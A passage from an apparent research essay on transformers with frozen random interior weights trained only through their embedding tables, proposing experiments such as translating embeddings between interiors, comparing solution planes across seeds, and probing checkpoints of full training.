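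Bektursun concludes that architecture isn't sufficient either, because the training loss of his frozen random transformer on copying and addition levelled off above that of an LSTM with a comparable number of parameters. Dong and colleagues' random transformers learned ten-digit addition with two layers but not with eight. Any useful bias must therefore also depend on depth, the scale of the random weights and how the input enters the network.

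Zhong and Andreas present the access view as an alternative to the view that the architecture only makes certain behaviour easy to learn. They take the success of embedding-only training as evidence for access. But embedding-only training is also learning by gradient descent, so it too succeeds only if good solutions are easy to find. Their experiment shows that the interior weights don't have to change, but it can't distinguish between these two explanations.

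### Tests that could separate the views

Moving trained tables to another random interior, comparing solutions across seeds, and following ordinary training over time could provide better evidence. A brief search of preprints found no study that tried the first or the last of these tests on a random transformer.

**Moving the tables.** Simply placing trained tables in a newly drawn interior would probably fail on any of the three views, so a translated version would be more informative. In the setting of the universality theorem, the old embedding satisfies $ER=W$, where $R$ comes from the old interior and $W$ describes the function. The new embedding has to satisfy $E'R'=W$, and one solution is

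$$E'=E\;\underbrace{R\,(R'^\top R')^{-1}R'^\top}_{\text{translator}}$$

The translator depends on the two interiors but not on the task, so if the program view is right, one translator should work for every task, much as a compiler can convert any program from one machine's language to another's. If each algorithm instead sits in its own accidental place in each random network, there is no reason to expect a translator for addition to work for retrieval.

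To test this, one could train embeddings for several tasks on one interior, keeping the unembedding fixed, and then fit a single linear map that makes the embeddings for some of these tasks work on a second interior. One would then test the map on the remaining tasks, because at width 1,024 it has about a million entries and could just learn the tasks used to fit it. Normalisation and MLPs would make an exact translation unlikely, but accuracy well above chance on a new task would still favour the program view.

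Zhong and Andreas did not compare the solutions found by their ten random transformers for each task. *Context Staircase* (2026) makes such a comparison for token embeddings in models trained from small initial weights. With the data, architecture and training settings fixed, different seeds led to visibly different arrangements of the final embeddings. Across ten seeds, the arrangements matched different frequencies of a common structure that the paper calls a signature.

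For modular addition, comparing frequencies would reveal little about a frozen interior. Renaming every number $a$ as $ca$ modulo 199, for some nonzero $c$, leaves the addition task unchanged but turns a circle of one frequency into a circle of another. The names of the numbers aren't part of the interior's input, so the interior can't make one frequency more likely than another. Any such preference must come from the starting values of the tables or from the training data.

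The directions in which the circle lies are more informative. One could train tables from different starting values on the same interior and compare the planes of the resulting circles. If the columns of $P$ and $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning two such planes, their overlap is

$$\tfrac12\,\|P^\top Q\|_F^2$$

where the squared norm is the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 1 for identical planes and averages 2/1,024, or about 0.002, for random ones.

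A high overlap would show that the interior steers training towards certain directions. Its heads might amplify those directions for any task, so the overlap between different tasks must also be measured. The access view would gain support if addition repeatedly used the same plane in a given interior and other tasks did not. If each new start led to a different plane, the interior would seem more like a programmable machine that can do the same task in many ways.

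**Following full training.** Zhong and Andreas leave open whether ordinary training gradually develops the mechanisms they found or takes a different route. One could save the tables $E_t$ and $U_t$ at regular intervals during full training, put them back around the original interior $F_0$, and measure the loss

$$\mathcal L(E_t,F_0,U_t)$$

If at some point this loss fell nearly as far as the full model's, ordinary training would have passed through an embedding-only solution. If it stayed high while the full model learned, the solution would depend on changes to the interior from the start.

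Bietti and colleagues studied the order of learning by freezing different matrices for the first 300 steps. They found that the second layer's output matrix had to learn first. It could do so while attention was still almost uniform, because the correct answer appeared somewhere in the context. Its output then provided a useful signal for training the attention scores. These were easier to learn when the second layer's scores came before the first layer's.

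A random transformer can't follow exactly this path because all these matrices are frozen. In the closest equivalent, the value vectors and unembedding would align first, so that the model favours values that appear in the list, and the marker vectors would sharpen the attention later. Checkpoints from embedding-only training would show whether this happens. If full training followed the same order, we would still need to measure how much the tables and the interior each contributed, since both are free to change and either can produce the match in an attention score.
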